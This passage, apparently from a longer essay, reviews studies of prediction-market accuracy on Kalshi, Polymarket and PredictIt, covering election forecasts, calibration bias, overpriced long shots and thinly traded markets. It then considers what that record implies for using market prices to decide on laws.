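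The models' mistakes during the campaign give Crane and Strumpf better evidence. For two weeks after the Democratic convention, Silver Bulletin's estimate of Trump's chances drifted up and then back down, which no market price did. The model included an adjustment for a temporary boost in the polls after the convention, which lowered Harris's chances when no boost appeared. Traders could ignore this adjustment if they thought it was wrong. However, Polymarket's lead over Kalshi may be partly due to the French trader who bet heavily on Trump there.

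The study also tests the complaint that markets reflect the politics of their traders. Kalshi's election traders were 86 per cent male, and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73 per cent of their money on Harris. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted. On PredictIt in 2016, where the betting limit restricted the most active traders, party loyalty mattered more. Registered Republicans put 58 per cent of their shares on Trump, compared with 36 per cent for registered Democrats. These results suggest that a market on a controversial law could forecast well even if its traders were unrepresentative, provided that enough of the money belonged to people who cared mainly about profit.

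Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, report less favourable results for the same election. They studied more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. According to the first version of their paper, PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance 93 per cent of the time, Kalshi 78 per cent and Polymarket 67 per cent.

An exchange with many close questions will have a low hit rate even if its prices are right, because perfectly calibrated contracts at 60 cents fail four times in ten. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Polymarket and Kalshi offered many bets on trivia, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word, and these were the least accurate. When Clinton and Huang controlled for market type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still more accurate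 than both. But in Crane and Strumpf's study, PredictIt had the worst score of the five markets on the presidency. The two studies used different measures and questions, and neither gives much reason to rank the exchanges.

Clinton and Huang's evidence on pricing is harder to dismiss. A contract on Trump and a contract on Harris should together cost $1. On 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices they studied didn't add up to $1, and opportunities for a safe profit increased as the election approached. Fees would make some of these gaps too small to exploit, but prices on different exchanges also often didn't move together from day to day, so at least some traders weren't responding sensibly to the news.

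### What a price of 70 cents has meant

Bürgi and colleagues checked 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 12,403 events, using prices from the ten days before each market closed. The share of contracts that paid out rose roughly in line with the price, and prices became more accurate as the close approached.

Averages across a whole exchange hide large differences between subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and waiting time, he fitted

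logit(true chance) = a + b·logit(price)

where logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. If a is close to zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices were too close to 50 per cent, and a slope below 1 means that they were too extreme. The next table uses his Kalshi slopes, ignoring a, to show how often an event priced at 70 cents would actually happen:

| Subject | 3–6 hours before the close | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | More than a month |
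|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 65% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

Prices in all three subjects were too close to 50 per cent more than a month ahead, as one would expect if traders dislike tying up their money. In politics, the bias remained a few hours before the close, when the wait can hardly have mattered. Le found a similar bias in political markets on Polymarket. On Kalshi, the bias was worse for trades of more than 100 contracts than for single contracts, so large bettors were not correcting it. The Polymarket results were too uncertain to confirm the same pattern there.

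Political markets on Kalshi also had the best Brier score of the six subjects Le studied, at 0.119, although their calibration was by far the worst. Their prices were like the forecasts of Ben, who could tell which measures would pass but wasn't confident enough. Poor calibration accounts for 0.024 of the score, so correcting the prices perfectly would lower it to about 0.095. That would require knowing the size of the bias, but Le's slopes vary widely across different kinds of political contract.

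The large number of trades makes these estimates look more precise than they are. Kalshi's political data contained 4.9 million trades but only about 850 separate events. Thousands of people may bet on one election, and all their bets depend on the same result. Accounting for this made Le's margins of error about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent.

### Overpriced long shots

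People have long overpaid for unlikely bets at racecourses, and many do the same in prediction markets. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of Kalshi contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60 per cent of their money. At that rate, a contract priced at 5 cents pays out only about 2 per cent of the time. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit on average. The bias appeared across many subjects, though there were some signs that it was shrinking.

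The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades and calculated the return on contracts below 10 cents in three ways:

| Method | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
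| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

The sign changes because some events have many contracts, such as a presidential election, which may have one for each candidate. Long shots tended to have lower returns in events with more contracts, and counting each event once reduces the influence of those events. Long shots also had lower returns in the events where they attracted the most money, which explains the large loss per dollar.

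The bias was clear in politics, where cheap contracts lost 16 per cent when each contract was weighted equally and 46 per cent when each dollar was. Cheap sports contracts showed no sign of a loss. Cheap weather contracts lost 25 per cent on one measure and gained 25 per cent on the other. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that combining cheap and expensive contracts, or early and late prices, can hide errors in opposite directions.

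It is risky for a legislature to take small market probabilities literally. If a contract on whether a new dam will fail costs 5 cents, the record of past markets is consistent with a true chance of 2 per cent or of slightly more than 5, and that difference could decide whether the dam is worth building.

### Markets with little money

Kalshi opened in July 2021 and soon offered weekly markets on vaccination and Covid cases, the kind of question that experts had hoped for. Each market attracted $8,000 on average, which is too little to be credible according to an article in the magazine Asterisk (2026). A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3 per cent chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December. Cases did exceed 35,000, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.94. One such miss could be chance, but the article reports several other big ones.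 No hospital system or public health body seems to have used the forecasts.

The House races in Crane and Strumpf's study had a similar problem. Kalshi opened the 24 district markets six days before the election and took $236,000 in bets, or less than $10,000 per district. The markets' average score of 0.241 was barely better than forecasting 50 per cent in every race. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192, and a trader who used it to bet against Kalshi would have earned 58 cents per dollar. On the presidency, where the main contracts drew $168 million, the same strategy would have lost 92 cents per dollar. Crane and Strumpf argue that traders had little reason to research markets with so little money at stake. But six days is a short test, and the House markets also had less time than the others to attract informed traders.

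Small markets can be accurate. The median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' sample, which excluded contracts with less than $1,000, drew only $8,982, not much more than a Covid market. The sample's prices were fairly accurate overall. Many of the contracts asked about things like tomorrow's highest temperature, for which good forecasts are free. A few traders with a few thousand dollars can set a price by copying a weather forecast. They are much less likely to produce a good forecast of a new virus or a housing law, because they have no existing forecast to copy.

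Several studies have looked for a direct link between trading volume and accuracy, with mixed results. Asterisk's article found one only for markets that lasted at least 90 days, which were about a quarter of its sample. Clinton and Huang found none after allowing for the type of question. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) analyzed 1,019 markets and found that the number of trades didn't help predict the Brier score either. Popular questions may attract many people who know nothing about them, so high volume doesn't guarantee well-informed trading.

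Designers can at least guess which markets will be small. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) studied 802,863 Polymarket contracts and found that the wording available before trading began strongly predicted later volume, with the subject mattering most. The predictions became unreliable when the platform changed, but a legislature could still expect a market on an office-conversion clause to attract less money than one on a presidential election.

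### Replications and approval ratings

An election happens whether or not anyone bets on it, but a market on a later judgement of a law depends on someone carrying out an evaluation. In that respect, it is more like a market on whether a scientific study will replicate. A team repeats the experiment, and traders bet on whether the new result will pass a test that the organisers chose beforehand. Le lists work by Dreber and colleagues (2015) and Camerer and colleagues (2016) among the research on such markets.

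The market Lehmann mentions, on whether psychology experiments would replicate, was right 75 per cent of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many of the experiments replicated. If half did, guessing would have been right only half the time. If three quarters failed, predicting failure every time would have been as accurate as the market.

Traders in replication markets can learn what unreliable studies tend to have in common, such as small samples and surprising claims, and apply this to the next study. Markets on laws would lack this advantage. Housing laws are less alike, and their evaluators have to decide what counts as success, while a replication team only has to apply a test. The trial in which forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions about the Industrial Revolution came closer to the judgement needed to evaluate a law, but it settled only eight claims.

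The most natural comparison for a public endorsement market is a bet on a president's approval rating, since both pay according to measured public opinion. Such bets exist, but their accuracy is still an open question. The large studies of Kalshi and Polymarket group contracts by broad subject, so their averages for politics would mix any approval bets with bets on elections and government decisions. Those averages can't show how well traders forecast a poll.

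Iowa's vote-share contracts are a reasonable substitute, because they paid in proportion to the votes each party received. The market usually beat the latest poll, but polls with a simple correction beat the market. Something similar could happen when forecasting approval of a law. If support for new housing laws usually falls by 10 points during construction and then recovers, a statistician with today's poll and a record of past laws might forecast the final figure at least as well as traders. Sponsors of a public endorsement market should therefore compare its prices with this kind of forecast as well as with the latest poll.

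Even if such a market proved accurate, its record would come from predicting ratings that people give within weeks, without hearing any evidence. Forecasting what a panel will think five years from now, after a week of deliberation, is a different task because traders would have to predict the arguments as well as the public's reaction to them.

### The argument in 2026

Asterisk's article is by a sceptic who built Google's current internal prediction market, was chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch. He accepts that the big markets can be accurate but complains that they mostly forecast things nobody needs to know. About 90 per cent of Kalshi's trading volume is on sport, and over 80 per cent of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections.

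He searched both exchanges for markets that could inform a decision and found 6,797, of which 1,710 were about policy. The policy markets drew $1.42 billion, but nearly half of this was on three questions: whether the American government would shut down, whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve, and whether the United States would ban TikTok. All three were about what the government would do, not whether its actions would make people better off.

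Markets he considers useful became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since, even though the platforms have grown. He also notes that Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years with little effect on institutions. His company would benefit if people turned from markets to AI forecasters, and his sample depends on his own judgment of which markets are useful. But the amounts of money he reports don't depend much on that judgment, and they show that people bet little on the questions that matter here.

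Crane and Strumpf, who are among the defenders, argue mainly that markets don't need a representative crowd, only enough traders who want to make money. They also cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright, in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment were at least as accurate as Bloomberg's survey of economists. The Asterisk article doesn't dispute the value of economic forecasts, but notes that professional economists and futures markets already provide them. It does credit prediction markets with speed, and cites the Council on Foreign Relations' report that the markets gave a 58 per cent chance of American strikes on Iran in June 2025, when many experts had dismissed the idea.

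The two sides mostly disagree about what the markets are for. The defenders have shown that prices can compete with good models when a lot of money is at stake and the result arrives soon, but the sceptic has shown that people rarely bet that much on public policy unless it is also entertaining. A government could heavily subsidise a market on a dull policy question, but neither side has tested how accurate that market would be.

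Evidence comparing prediction markets with unpaid forecasters is also limited. An Asterisk article found too few shared questions to tell whether Kalshi and Polymarket were more accurate than Metaculus or Manifold. If averaging unpaid forecasts works as well, a legislature could use it to avoid many of the manipulation and refund problems that come with real bets. But it would lose the traders who do research because they expect to profit from it.

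### Applying the record to laws

Political prices tend to stay too close to 50 per cent, and this bias probably carries over, since it appeared on both exchanges and is usually worse over long periods. If the bias affects every option equally, it doesn't change which one has the highest price. A rule that passes a law when its contract costs more than 50 cents would therefore produce the same result with or without the bias.

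If prices are too close to 50 per cent, a rule that requires a minimum gap between them can reject a law that should pass. Suppose the price of a fall in rents is 60 cents if a housing law passes and 50 cents if it fails. With Le's slope for political contracts more than a month ahead, those prices correspond to chances of about 67 and 50 per cent, so the real gap is 17 points instead of 10. A legislature that required a gap of 15 points would reject the law even though the real gap is large enough. It could lower the requirement to 9 points, but it would have to trust that a slope estimated mostly from elections and political appointments also applies to rents.

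The evidence is weaker for forecasts made far in advance. Bürgi and colleagues studied prices from at most ten days before the close, Le grouped together all forecasts made more than a month ahead, and Asterisk's longest test began 90 days before the result. Iowa's success at more than 100 days is encouraging, but an election campaign has a fixed date and a steady supply of polls. None of these results shows how accurate a price would be ten years before a verdict on a law, when traders can't yet know how the economy will change or who the judges will be.

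On questions of value, a good score would show that traders can predict a panel's rulings, but not that the panel is right. It would still be good evidence that prices can substitute for the panel's rulings on laws it never reviews.

A legislature could collect that evidence for itself, but it would take many years. Suppose laws priced at 70 cents actually win approval 81 per cent of the time, as Le's slope for distant political contracts implies. The legislature would need about 67 independent verdicts on laws at that price before it could be reasonably confident that 70 was too low. If its judges reviewed one law in ten, it would need about 670 laws priced near 70 cents to get those verdicts. Combining laws at all prices to estimate a single slope would reduce that number. But if each verdict came ten years after its law, the legislature would have to act on uncorrected prices for at least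 the first decade.
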